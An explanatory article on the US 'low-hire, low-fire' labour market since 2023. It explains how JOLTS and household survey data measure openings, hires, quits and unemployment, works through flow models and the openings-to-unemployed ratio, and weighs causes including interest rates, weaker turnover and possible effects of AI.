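# The low-hire, low-fire labour market in the United States, and whether AI is one of its causes

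## How the United States counts openings, hires and unemployed workers

In a low-hire, low-fire labour market, employers hire few new workers and lay off few existing ones, so people without jobs find it hard to get one. The United States has had such a market since about 2023. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) put hires in October 2026 at 3.4% of employment and layoffs at 1%, near a historic low. Economists disagree about the cause. Possible causes include the interest-rate rises that began in 2022, employers' caution, a labour force that is ageing and growing more slowly, and artificial intelligence, which may let firms do without people they would otherwise have hired.

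Most of the evidence for and against these explanations comes from two monthly surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau uses the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) to ask employers about jobs, and the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts on its behalf, to ask households about people. Figures from the two often appear side by side, but the surveys count different things on different days.

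### What employers report

JOLTS surveys a random sample of about 21,000 establishments. An establishment is usually a single place of business, such as a factory, shop or office, so a large company may have hundreds. The survey covers private employers outside farming and all levels of civilian government. It leaves out the self-employed, farm workers and domestic workers, according to *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook.

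The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job as open if, on the last business day of the month, a specific position exists and there is work for it, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026, release for September). It excludes positions open only to internal candidates or to workers on layoff, and jobs that someone has accepted but not yet started. A "help wanted" sign or word of mouth counts as active recruiting, so it is unclear how hard some employers are trying to fill the jobs they post.

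A hire is any addition to the payroll during the month, including part-time and seasonal workers, people who return after a layoff of more than seven days, and transfers from another site of the same firm. Someone who moves straight from one employer to another counts as a hire, as does someone who has been out of work for a year.

The Bureau divides departures, or separations, into three kinds. A quit is a voluntary departure other than a retirement or a transfer. The category of layoffs and discharges covers every departure the employer initiates. It is broader than the everyday word "layoff" because it includes firing for misconduct, the end of a seasonal job and an unpaid suspension of more than seven days. The third kind covers retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to other sites, and accounted for only 313,000 of the 5.3 million separations in September 2026.

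The Bureau turns these counts into rates:

- openings rate = openings ÷ (employment + openings) × 100
- hires rate = hires ÷ employment × 100

The quit and layoff rates use the second formula. In September 2026 employers had 7.5 million openings (4.5%). Over the month they made 5.4 million hires (3.4%), while 3.4 million workers quit (2.1%) and employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million (1.0%).

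### What households report

Each month Census Bureau interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households, with about 110,000 people aged 16 and over. They ask about one reference week, usually the one that includes the 12th. A household stays in the sample for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more, so about three-quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers ask what each person did, not whether they are unemployed, and a computer applies the definitions to the answers. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the reference week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they did no work that week, were available to start a job, and made at least one active effort to find one in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application or calling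 an employer. Reading job advertisements does not count as an active effort. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count as unemployed whether or not they search. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect how a person is classified.

The unemployment statistics cover civilians aged 16 and over who do not live in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The labour force is made up of the employed and the unemployed, and everyone else is outside it. Most people outside it are retired, studying or looking after a family, but some want a job and have stopped looking. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed, so it can fall because job seekers give up. It also does not show how many employed people are looking for a better job, since interviewers do not ask them.

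Interviewers also record how long each unemployed person has been looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines the "long-term unemployed" as people who have been looking for 27 weeks or more without a break. Because these searches are still in progress, and the survey has no question about how long a successful search took, the average duration that the Bureau publishes does not measure how long it takes to find a job.

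### Stocks and flows

The Bureau counts openings and unemployed people at a point in time, as stocks, but adds up hires, quits and layoffs over a whole month, as flows. An invented packaging plant with 99 people on its payroll in mid-September 2026 illustrates the difference.

On 3 September the plant lays off a packer called Rosa. On the 8th it advertises for a forklift driver, who starts on the 21st. A machine operator quits on the 18th to join a rival, and the plant advertises for a replacement on the 24th. That job is still open on the 30th, the last business day of the month, when openings are counted. The plant therefore reports one opening, one hire, one quit and one layoff. Its openings rate is 1 ÷ (99 + 1), or 1%. The forklift job was open for nearly two weeks but isn't counted as an opening, because the plant filled it before the 30th.

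The number of jobs open on a given day is roughly the number that employers post each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. If firms post 100 jobs a month and take half a month to fill each, about 50 are open at any time. If that number fell to 25, firms could be posting half as many jobs or filling them twice as fast. Similarly, the number of unemployed people can be the same whether many people become unemployed each month and stay so briefly, or few do and stay so for a long time.

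Rosa applies to a warehouse on 9 September. In the reference week, which runs from the 6th to the 12th, she has no job, is available for work and has looked for it, so she is unemployed. She starts at the warehouse on the 28th and is employed in the October reference week. This is a flow from unemployment into work, and the job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who make that move within a month. If the plant had laid her off on 14 September instead, her two weeks without work would have fallen between the reference weeks, and the household survey would have counted her as employed in both months. JOLTS would still have recorded a layoff and a hire. The machine operator also adds a quit and a hire to the employer data without ever being unemployed. Hires can therefore fall while exits from unemployment hold steady, or the reverse.

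The government also counts unemployed people and job openings about two weeks apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *There was 1.0 unemployed person per job opening in May 2026* (2026) divides 7.3 million unemployed people, counted in the middle of the month, by 7.6 million openings, counted at the end. The gap rarely matters much unless the market is changing quickly, as it did in the spring of 2020.

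### Sampling noise

Both surveys are samples, so small movements in them may be chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates a 90% chance that its monthly estimate of unemployment is within about 300,000 of what a full count would find. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* gives a wider margin, with a 90% chance that the true unemployment rate is between 4.0% and 4.6% when the published rate is 4.3%. By either estimate, a monthly change of a tenth of a percentage point is weak evidence of a real change in unemployment.

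JOLTS is noisier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described openings as "little changed" between August and September 2026, although they rose by 333,000. Reuters' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026) reported that the hires rate had risen from 3.1% to 3.5% in one month and described this as a possible sign that the labour market was recovering. By August the rate had fallen to 3.3%.

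Figures for single industries fluctuate even more, which matters for any argument about AI that relies on them. Openings in finance and insurance fell by 42,000 in September 2026, to 289,000, and then, according to Irwin, rose by 162,000 in October. That is an increase of more than half, in an industry that made only about 104,000 hires in September, and several more months of data are needed before drawing conclusions from it.

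### Falling response rates

Fewer people and firms now answer these surveys. Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate of the household survey fell from 87% to 69%, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In the payroll survey, a much larger survey of employers that supplies the monthly figure for job growth, it fell from 62% to 42%. The JOLTS response rate fell the most, from 68% in April 2014 to 33.2% about a decade later, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. At that rate, roughly 7,000 of the 21,000 establishments surveyed reply.

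Fewer replies mean wider margins of error. In April 2025 the Bureau loosened its standard for the household survey, which now has to be able to detect a change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate rather than 0.2. Bias would be a more serious problem. It arises when the people or firms that do not reply differ from those that do, and a larger sample does not fix it. The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the household survey's unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021.

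JOLTS has a partial safeguard for hires and separations, but not for openings. Hires minus separations should equal the change in employment, so each month the Bureau adjusts both series to make the difference track the payroll survey. But if high-turnover firms were the ones that had stopped replying, JOLTS would understate hires and separations together, making the market look more low-hire, low-fire than it is. The adjustment would not catch this error because the difference between the two would still look right. There is no sign that this has happened on a scale that could explain the low hires rate, but the possibility is a reason to check the JOLTS figures against household data.

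### Revisions

The Bureau revises each month's JOLTS figures in the next release, using late replies and a recalculated seasonal adjustment. In the release for September 2026, it raised its August estimate of layoffs by 127,000, to 1.8 million. Once a year it also rescales the last five years of JOLTS figures to match corrected employment totals from the payroll survey. Those corrections can be large. The most recent one lowered employment in March 2025 by 0.5%. Figures from the household survey also shift each year when the Bureau brings in new population totals.

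The annual revision lowered the estimate of job openings in September 2025 by roughly half a million. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) reported openings "unchanged at 7.7 million" in October, which implies about the same number in September. The Bureau now puts September at 7.2 million. According to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), the first estimate for October 2026 was 7.7 million, the same as the first estimate for October 2025. The first estimates therefore show no recovery in openings over the year. A recovery appears only in comparison with the revised 2025 figures, and the 2026 figures have not yet been revised.

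### The missing month

Interviewers collected no household data for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. Rodgers points out in *A Missing Piece* that this is the only gap in the public monthly series since January 1976. Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump had dismissed as head of the Bureau that summer, explained in PBS News' *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown* that employers keep payroll records and could report their October figures later, but interviewers could not ask households in December what they had been doing in one particular week of October. JOLTS therefore has data for October 2025, but there is no unemployment rate for that month, so any ratio that combines the two is missing a value.

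The missing October survey also affected data for other months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the response rate in November was 64.0%, the lowest in the series, and that the unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September. The job-finding rate was affected more because it requires data on the same person in two consecutive months, and no one can link September to October or October to November. Measures of long-term unemployment also have a break. Interviewers normally ask people once how long they have been looking for work, then add four or five weeks at each later interview, but in November they had to ask every job seeker again. The household data are therefore weakest in late 2025, when openings reached their low and the data would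 have been most useful.

### Chronology

- 2021–22: employers compete for workers after the pandemic, and the openings rate climbs from 4.8% in January 2021 to a peak of 7.5% in March 2022.
- March 2022: the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, starts to raise interest rates from near zero to bring down inflation.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2025: the Trump administration raises tariffs on most imports and tightens immigration policy.
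- 2026: openings recover, from a low of 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, on Irwin's figures.

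## What makes a labour market low-hire and low-fire

An employer that wants to stop growing can hire less or lay off more. US employers have mostly hired less, as the economist Berger (2026) describes in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*.

Some people use "fire" in "low-hire, low-fire" to mean layoffs, and others use it to mean separations of every kind. As Bruce Fallick points out in the Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026), it does not refer specifically to dismissals for misconduct. Quits greatly outnumber layoffs in most years, so a low separation rate mainly means that few workers are quitting, while a low layoff rate means that employers are keeping their workers.

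The phrase "low hiring, low firing" dates back to at least August 2024, when an article on Advisor Perspectives (2024), a site for financial advisers, used it. Many people credit the phrase to Jerome Powell, who was chair of the Federal Reserve when he described "a low firing, low hiring environment" at a press conference on 17 September 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2025). He said young people and minorities were struggling to find jobs in it. Axios' *The no-hire, no-fire labor market* (2024), published in October 2024, explained that companies avoid both hiring and firing because they fear being unprepared for a boom or a slump, while workers who see how hard it is to get hired do not quit.

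### Comparison with a recession and a boom

The rates below for 2009, 2019 and 2022 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average rate of job openings 5.7 percent in 2023* (2024), and those for 2025 come from the bureau's release for January 2026. These are all annual averages, but the October 2026 rates, which Irwin reports, cover a single month.

| | Hires rate | Quits rate | Layoff rate |
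|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (recession) | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2019 (before the pandemic) | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2022 (boom) | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| October 2026 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Hiring in 2025 was closer to its 2009 level than to its 2019 level. The hires rate had last been 3.3% in 2011 and 2012, when unemployment averaged more than 8%. The present differs from a recession because layoffs are low. In 2009 employers cut hiring and laid people off at the same time, and the monthly layoff rate peaked at 2.0%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026).

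The layoff rate is about 1%, as it was in the boom of 2022, but hires and quits are now lower. Fallick notes that the two usually rise and fall together and that both fall in recessions, so it is odd for them to be low when layoffs are low too. Fallick attributes this to a decline in turnover that began decades before the pandemic.

Turnover is also low in much of continental Europe, but for a different reason. In countries such as France and Italy, the law makes it slow or expensive to dismiss permanent staff, so employers are more cautious about hiring. Turnover there stays low in both good and bad years. Most US employers can dismiss workers at will, so the low US layoff rate reflects employers' current preferences and could rise within weeks if those change.

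The hires rate fell in every major industry between 2022 and 2025: from 7.4% to 5.7% in leisure and hospitality, from 3.6% to 2.4% in manufacturing, from 3.5% to 2.6% in information (which includes software publishing and media) and from 1.8% to 1.4% in government. Retail, restaurants and hotels account for more than a third of the 13.9 million fall in annual hires, and information for less than 3%. From 2024 to 2025, hires rose in finance and insurance and in professional and business services, but kept falling in retail and health care. A cause that affects only office work therefore cannot explain most of the decline.

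The fall in hiring also varies by state. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average hires rates for total nonfarm by state, not seasonally adjusted*, Georgia's rate fell from 5.5% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2025, while New York's barely changed, from 3.2% to 3.1%.

### How flows determine the unemployment rate

A simple model shows how weak hiring can raise unemployment without any increase in layoffs. Suppose that everyone in the labour force is either employed or unemployed. Each month a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, so *f* is the job-finding rate. If *u* is the unemployment rate, the people who become unemployed in a month make up *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force, and those who leave unemployment make up *fu*. Unemployment stops changing when the two are equal:

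*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*

Solving for *u* gives the steady-state unemployment rate:

*u* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

In early 2023 unemployment was about 3.5%. About 30% of unemployed people found work each month, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). These figures imply that the monthly separation rate, *s*, was about 1.1% (0.30 × 0.035 ÷ 0.965). By January 2026 the job-finding rate had dropped to 25%. If *s* had stayed the same, steady-state unemployment would have risen to about 4.2%.

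In this example, unemployment rises by 0.7 percentage points although no more people lose their jobs than before. Layoff figures and new claims for unemployment benefits would not show the change, because both count people entering unemployment. Unemployment rises because people stay unemployed longer. If the job-finding rate *f* is constant throughout a search, the average search lasts 1 ÷ *f* months, which here rises from 3.3 months to 4. Benefit claims followed this pattern in 2024. The White House's *Learning About Churning* (2025) noted that new claims were low and steady while the number of people continuing to claim was somewhat elevated.

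The same economists were not very worried, arguing that lower hiring is consistent with a solid labour market if fewer people are also leaving work. They treated the absence of extra layoffs as a key sign of health. Such an offset is possible under the formula, since unemployment would have stayed at 3.5% if *s* had fallen from 1.1% to 0.9% as *f* fell from 30% to 25%. But by their own figures, unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.1% in December 2024, so the offset was only partial. Even a full offset would leave unemployed people searching for longer.

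By the same logic, unemployment can be low even when turnover is very low. If *s* were 0.3% and *f* were 7%, unemployment would be 4.1%, about the same as in the United States now, but the average search would last 14 months. Low rates of both job loss and job finding have long been typical of continental Europe.

### How quickly unemployment could rise

In September 2025, Powell worried that people who lost their jobs would find little hiring going on, so that a rise in layoffs "could very quickly flow into higher unemployment". If *s* rose from 1.1% to 1.5% while *f* stayed at 25%, steady-state unemployment would rise from 4.2% to about 5.7%. Most of that increase would come early, with the unemployment rate going from 4.2% to about 5.1% in the first three months.

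Low hiring makes the rise in unemployment only slightly larger if the job-finding rate holds. At the 30% rate of early 2023, the same increase in job loss would have taken unemployment from 3.5% to 4.8%, a rise of 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.5. The greater danger is that the job-finding rate would fall, because when more people compete for a fixed number of jobs, each has a smaller chance of getting one. At 4.2% unemployment and a 25% job-finding rate, about 1% of the labour force moves from unemployment into work each month. If employers kept hiring only that number of unemployed people while *s* rose to 1.5%, unemployment would climb by about 0.4 points a month until employers hired more people or laid off fewer.

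The model leaves out everyone who is outside the labour force. The San Francisco Fed economists found that only 4–5% of these people start work in a typical month, but there are so many of them that they make up two-thirds of all moves from not working into work. Unemployment also rises when a graduate starts looking for a first job and falls when a discouraged job seeker gives up, even though nobody has lost or found a job. An *s* calculated from the unemployment rate, as in the example above, includes the effects of these movements, so it is not the JOLTS layoff rate, even though both are close to 1%. The two also differ because some people who quit become unemployed and some who are laid off do not.

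The model also assumes that every unemployed person has the same chance of finding work. It leaves out moves from one employer to another because they don't change the number of people employed or unemployed, but those moves matter a great deal for hiring.

### Why few quits mean few hires

Employment grows by the difference between hires and separations. Rearranged, this gives an identity that holds for any firm, industry or country:

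hires = separations + employment growth

Hires can therefore be low because few people leave their jobs, because employment is growing slowly, or both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022 and 2025, in thousands, show how much each contributed:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 76,832 | 62,972 | −13,860 |
| Separations | 72,251 | 62,803 | −9,448 |
| – quits | 50,503 | 38,029 | −12,474 |
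| – layoffs and all other separations | 21,748 | 24,774 | +3,026 |
| Employment growth | 4,581 | 169 | −4,412 |

Employers made 77 million hires in 2022 and 63 million in 2025. About two-thirds of that fall matches a fall in separations, and the other third matches slower employment growth. Employment grew by 4.6 million in 2022 and hardly at all in 2025. Quits fell by 12.5 million between the two years, nearly as much as hires did, while layoffs and other separations rose by 3 million. "Low-fire" refers to the level of layoffs, which is low even though layoffs rose by 1.2 million between 2024 and 2025.

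When fewer workers quit, employers have fewer people to replace, so they hire less. But a cut in hiring also reduces quits, because workers mostly quit when another employer wants them. The identity cannot show which change caused the other. The pay gain from changing jobs had also shrunk. At the height of the 2022 boom, pay rose up to 8 percentage points faster for people who changed jobs than for those who stayed, according to data from the payroll processor ADP reported by Axios. In September 2024, it rose only 1.9 points faster. In Marketplace's *What a "little changed" job market looks like from a recruiting perspective* (2026), Jill Eubank of the staffing agency Randstad recalls times when an extra $10,000 would win over a reluctant candidate, but says "it's not that way right now."

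Economists use the term vacancy chain for the way one job move leads to others. Suppose an insurer creates a job for a senior analyst and hires someone from a bank. The bank fills the gap with someone from an accounting firm, and the accounting firm replaces that person with a graduate who was out of work. One new job has produced three hires and two quits, and total employment has risen by one. If the bank doesn't hire a replacement, the chain ends after one hire, total employment is no higher than before, and the graduate remains out of work.

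The length of a chain depends on how often employers hire from one another and how often they refill the jobs that people leave. If half of all hires come from other employers and every vacated job gets refilled, each new job leads to two hires on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If employers refill only 80% of vacated jobs, the average falls to about 1.7, and one chain in six ends before it reaches anyone without a job. These proportions are invented, but the example shows how employers can reduce hiring across the economy without laying anyone off, by leaving some jobs empty when people quit. The Advisor Perspectives article described many employers as doing this in 2024.

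People without jobs tend to enter at the bottom of such chains. Equitable Growth's *Understanding changes in movement on the U.S. job ladder* summarises research by John Haltiwanger, Henry Hyatt and Erika McEntarfer, who found that in expansions better-paying firms grow by poaching workers from lower-paying ones, while low-wage firms hire people who had no job. When workers at low-wage firms stop moving up, they leave fewer openings for people without jobs.

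### Who is finding it harder to get work

The best evidence on which job seekers have lost out is an August 2026 San Francisco Fed letter by Ingrid Chen, Marianna Kudlyak and Riva Mikhlin. They matched individuals' Current Population Survey records from one month to the next to calculate the shares of unemployed people and of people outside the labour force who moved into work. Both shares typically rise in an expansion, but they peaked around January 2023. By January 2026, the share had fallen from 30% to 25% among unemployed people and from 4.9% to 4.2% among people outside the labour force.

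The average job-finding rate can fall because rates fall within groups or because groups with lower rates make up more of the total. Suppose half of unemployed people have a 40% chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 20% chance, so the average is 30%. If the second group grows to three-quarters of the total, the average drops to 25% although nobody's chances have changed. The economists used a shift-share decomposition to measure how much of the fall came from changes in the mix of ages, sexes and education levels, and how much came from falling rates within those groups. For unemployed people, nearly all of the decline came from falling rates within groups. For people outside the labour force, an ageing population also contributed.

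The share of unemployed college graduates who found work within a month fell by 30% between early 2023 and early 2026, the largest fall of any education group. The rate fell by 18% for people with some college education and rose for those who had not finished high school. By age, the fall was particularly large among people aged 35 to 54.

Among people outside the labour force, the pattern was almost the reverse. The rate fell by 20% for those aged 16 to 24 and by 16% for those aged 25 to 34, but changed little for those aged 35 to 64. It fell by 23% for people with only a high-school diploma and did not fall for college graduates.

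The last sustained decline in job-finding rates, from December 2006 to December 2009, was much deeper. The rate for unemployed people fell by about 13 percentage points, or 45%, and the rate for people outside the labour force fell by 1.3 points, or 24%. Unemployment rose from 4.4% to 9.9%. That decline affected people at every level of education. The recent one is concentrated among unemployed graduates and prime-age workers, who normally find jobs quickly even in weak markets, so the San Francisco Fed economists suspect structural causes more than an ordinary downturn. The possible causes they name include cuts at technology firms and government contractors, the removal of layers of management, and early effects of AI.

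The contrast with 2006–09 is strong evidence that something other than a mild recession is responsible, but it does not favour any one of these causes, since the letter does not break job finding down by occupation or industry. Some of the fall is probably a return to normal after an exceptional boom. The comparison starts at a peak, in January 2023, and a rate of 25% is still within the 25–30% range that the economists call typical, though at the bottom of it. The decomposition also does not control for why people became unemployed or how long they had been looking for work, both of which affect their chances of finding a job.

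### The bottom rung

The San Francisco Fed figures for young people outside the labour force fit other accounts in which young people suffer when hiring slows. Someone leaving school or university has no job to keep, so low layoffs don't protect them. According to the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), the share of young adults in work has fallen since April 2023 relative to the share of prime-age adults in work. Berger finds that the market has deteriorated much more for young people at every level of education, not just graduates.

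Cheremukhin and Rincker of the Dallas Fed go further and dispute the label in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken* (May 2026). They argue that unemployed people looking for work face "hire-less, fire-more" conditions, while people who already have jobs enjoy a fairly healthy market. They draw on research that divides the population into sectors. About 55% of people belong to a primary sector with high wages, secure jobs and almost no risk of unemployment. A secondary sector with 14% of the population accounts for 61% of unemployment. An average over both can look stable while conditions in the secondary sector get worse.

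Their case that firing is high depends on the baseline. An older workforce with less turnover should produce fewer layoffs, so a rate that would have been low in 2005 may be high today. The researchers estimate that firing is above both this declining trend and its pre-pandemic level, and that hiring from unemployment is below normal. On the JOLTS measure, however, the layoff rate in 2025 was slightly below its 2019 level. Firing has risen since 2022, but whether it is above normal depends on the measure used and on a trend that, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can estimate precisely.

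Cheremukhin and Rincker also estimated how much each flow contributed to unemployment by simulating the rate with other flows held fixed. Unemployment rose by 0.83 percentage points between December 2023 and November 2025. They attribute 0.49 points to weaker hiring and 0.40 to increased firing, or roughly half each. The earlier formula example, in which a lower job-finding rate alone raised unemployment by 0.7 points, began in January 2023, when job finding was at its peak, so the two results need not conflict. But the even split is approximate. For January 2025, the estimated contributions of hiring and firing add up to almost twice the actual rise in unemployment, and the November 2025 figure comes from the month when the household survey was at its weakest.

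The researchers' most original claim is that vacancy chains no longer reach the unemployed. They measured how closely changes in unemployment followed changes in job-to-job moves a few months earlier. In the 2010s, unemployment reliably fell after job-to-job moves rose, but recently that link has weakened or disappeared. They offer three possible reasons: new jobs may demand skills, including AI skills, that unemployed people lack; firms that hired too many people in 2022 may be shrinking by not replacing those who leave; and nervous employers may prefer to pay more for someone with a proven record than to risk hiring someone without a job.

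A weak statistical link does not prove that the job ladder is broken. Cheremukhin and Rincker found that the link also collapsed in the late 1990s, when unemployment was falling to its lowest level in almost 30 years and people without jobs were finding them easily. Their account also requires a revival of job-to-job moves, which they date to 2025. Pay data support this, since the premium for switching jobs had rebounded by early 2026, but the JOLTS data do not. Quits fell by 1.3 million in 2025, and the quits rate was still only 2.1% in October 2026. Unemployment has not risen as they feared, either. It fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.1% in October 2026, although the hires rate had barely moved.

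## The ratio of job openings to unemployed workers

During 2026 openings rose and unemployment fell, but hiring hardly changed. Economists often measure the tightness of the labour market by V/U, the number of job openings divided by the number of unemployed people. In May 2026 there were 7.6 million openings and 7.3 million unemployed people, so V/U was 1.04. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the inverse, unemployed people per opening, which falls as the market tightens. In May it was 0.96, which the Bureau rounds to 1.0.

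In October 2026, the latest month with both figures, there were about 1.09 job openings per unemployed person, or 0.92 unemployed people per opening. *Small employers are hiring fastest* (Sellers, 2026) reports 7.74 million openings that month. The number of unemployed people is estimated from November data. *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (Money Tracker Daily, 2026) lists 6.9 million unemployed in November, and *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.03%, down 0.11 percentage points from October. These figures imply a labour force of about 171 million and about 7.1 million unemployed people in October.

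### From two openings per unemployed person to one

The table gives the Bureau's figure for selected months, with V/U calculated from it. The October 2026 row uses the estimate above.

| | Unemployed people per opening | Openings per unemployed person (V/U) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| October 2019 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| April 2020 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| March 2022 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| July 2023 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
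| July 2024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| December 2025 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| May 2026 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| October 2026 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Openings reached a record 12.3 million in March 2022, according to KSL's *Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*. Tightness then fell for more than three years and was lowest from August 2025 to March 2026. The Bureau's figure was 1.1 in each of those months except January, when it was 1.0, and October, which has no figure. Sources differ on when openings reached their low. KSL puts it in March 2026, at 6.9 million, but Irwin reports an openings rate of 4.0% for December 2025, which implies only about 6.6 million.

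Most of the fall in V/U came from the drop in job openings. Between March 2022 and May 2026, openings fell by 38%, while the number of unemployed rose from about 6 million to 7.3 million. If openings had stayed at 12.3 million, the rise in unemployment alone would have lowered V/U only from 2 to about 1.7. An error in the count of openings would therefore greatly affect the ratio.

The recovery in 2026 is small enough that revisions could erase much of it. Openings rose by 214,000 in October, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of June openings by nearly as much, 177,000, in its release for July. If the next annual revision lowers October's openings by half a million, as the last one did for September 2025, October's ratio of openings to unemployed workers will fall to 1.02.

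### Why economists use the ratio

If a town has 100 openings and 100 unemployed people, and employers make 50 hires a month, half of the job seekers find work each month and half of the openings get filled. If the number of openings then doubles to 200, hires go up but don't double, because employers are competing for the same 100 people. If hires rise to 70, a job seeker's chance of finding work rises from 50% to 70%, while an employer's chance of filling a job falls from 50% to 35%. Both chances depend on the number of openings per job seeker. A town ten times the size with the same ratio would have the same two rates, at least in the standard version of what economists call the matching function.

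Tightness also affects pay. An employer who expects a long wait for a replacement has a reason to offer more, and a worker with several openings to choose from can turn down a poor offer. This fits the boom of 2022, when tightness was about 2 and people who changed jobs got much larger pay rises than those who stayed.

### Is a ratio of 1 full employment?

US law requires the government and the Federal Reserve to pursue full or maximum employment, but does not specify what unemployment rate that means. In *u∗ = √uv*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) propose that the economy is at full employment when there is one job opening for each unemployed person. They consider the labour market too slack when there are fewer openings than unemployed people, and too tight when there are more.

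Policymakers more often use the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation stays stable. Michaillat and Saez object that stable inflation does not guarantee an efficient use of labour. They look instead for the unemployment rate that wastes the least labour. They count both unemployment and the time employees spend recruiting as waste, because both produce almost nothing of value to society. The unemployed share of the labour force is *u*, and job openings as a share of the labour force are *v*. If each opening takes up the time of one full-time worker, the share of the labour force doing productive work is 1 − *u* − *v*, so the least labour is wasted when *u* + *v* is smallest.

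Policy cannot simply reduce both, because openings tend to rise when unemployment falls. Michaillat and Saez approximate this relation, the Beveridge curve, as

*uv* = *A*

where *A* is a constant. Replacing *v* with *A*/*u* makes the total waste *u* + *A*/*u*. Its derivative is 1 − *A*/*u*², which is zero when *u*² = *A*. Since *A* is also *uv*, the minimum comes where *u* = *v*, and V/U is 1. For example, 6% unemployment and 3% openings waste 9% of the labour force. Moving along the same curve to about 4.2% of each would waste 8.5%.

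The full-employment rate of unemployment is √(*uv*), where *u* is the unemployment rate and *v* is job openings as a share of the labour force. In October 2026 unemployment was 4.14% and openings were about 4.5% of the labour force, which gives a full-employment rate of about 4.3%. Unemployment was below that rate, so by this test the market was slightly too tight. This is unusual. Michaillat and Saez find that the US labour market has been too tight only during major wars and around the pandemic, from late 2018 to early 2020 and again from mid-2021 to mid-2024.

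The efficient ratio is exactly 1 only if each opening takes up exactly one worker's time. Michaillat and Saez base this assumption on two surveys, one from 1997 that implies 0.92 workers per opening and one from 2011 that implies 1.17. If an opening takes up the time of *k* workers, the efficient ratio is 1/*k*. Their two estimates therefore put full employment at a ratio between 0.85 and 1.09, a range that includes both the low of late 2025 and the recovery of October 2026.

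The efficient ratio depends even more on other assumptions. Ahn (2024), in *The Full-Employment Rate of Unemployment in the U.S. by Michaillat and Saez*, considers a case where an extra job seeker adds more to hiring than an extra opening does, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The efficient ratio then drops to 3/7, or about 0.43, and even the market of late 2025 would have been much too tight. Job loss rises in bad times in Ahn's example, so openings and unemployment follow the same curve as before, and plotting them against each other cannot show which ratio is right.

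Hobijn (2024), in *Discussion of u∗ = √uv by Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez*, accepts that job openings are a good guide to changes in employers' demand for workers, but says they are not a good guide to its level. Many people are hired without an opening, and many openings are filled by people who already have jobs. A criterion that compares the number of openings with the number of unemployed people is reliable only if the level is accurate. Hobijn also points out that the calculation leaves out the inflation that a high ratio may cause.

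A national ratio can also obscure large differences between groups. Ahn applied the formula separately to the primary sector of the labour market, where jobs are secure, and to the secondary sector. He found that the primary sector rarely has any slack, while the secondary sector always does. By the same formula, Black workers did not reach full employment until 2019.

Michaillat and Saez offer a rule that anyone can apply as soon as the data come out, and Hobijn considers it a useful starting point for discussion. But the efficient ratio is uncertain by more than the actual ratio has moved since 2024, so the rule cannot show whether the market is now too slack or too tight. The ratio also has little to do with how much employers hire. There were 0.8 or 0.9 unemployed people per opening in 2019 and about the same number in October 2026, but the hires rate fell from 3.9% to 3.4%.

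### What an opening is worth

A ghost listing is a job advertisement that the employer does not intend to fill, at least for now. A firm might leave one up to collect applications for later. JOLTS is less exposed to this problem than a count of online advertisements, because the Bureau's definition of an opening requires active recruiting. But the Bureau relies on employers to apply that test, and someone filling in the form may just count the listings on the company's website. If ghost listings were a constant share of openings, they would make the market look tighter than it is in every year but would not affect the trend. They can help explain why hiring has weakened relative to openings only if their share has grown, and JOLTS has no question that would show whether it has.

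Employers also differ in how hard they try to fill real jobs. Economists call this effort recruiting intensity. Of two managers with one opening each, one may offer a signing bonus and interview every day, while the other offers low pay, insists on five years' experience and looks at applications once a month. If more managers behave like the second, the same number of openings will produce fewer hires, and V/U will make work look easier to find than it is.

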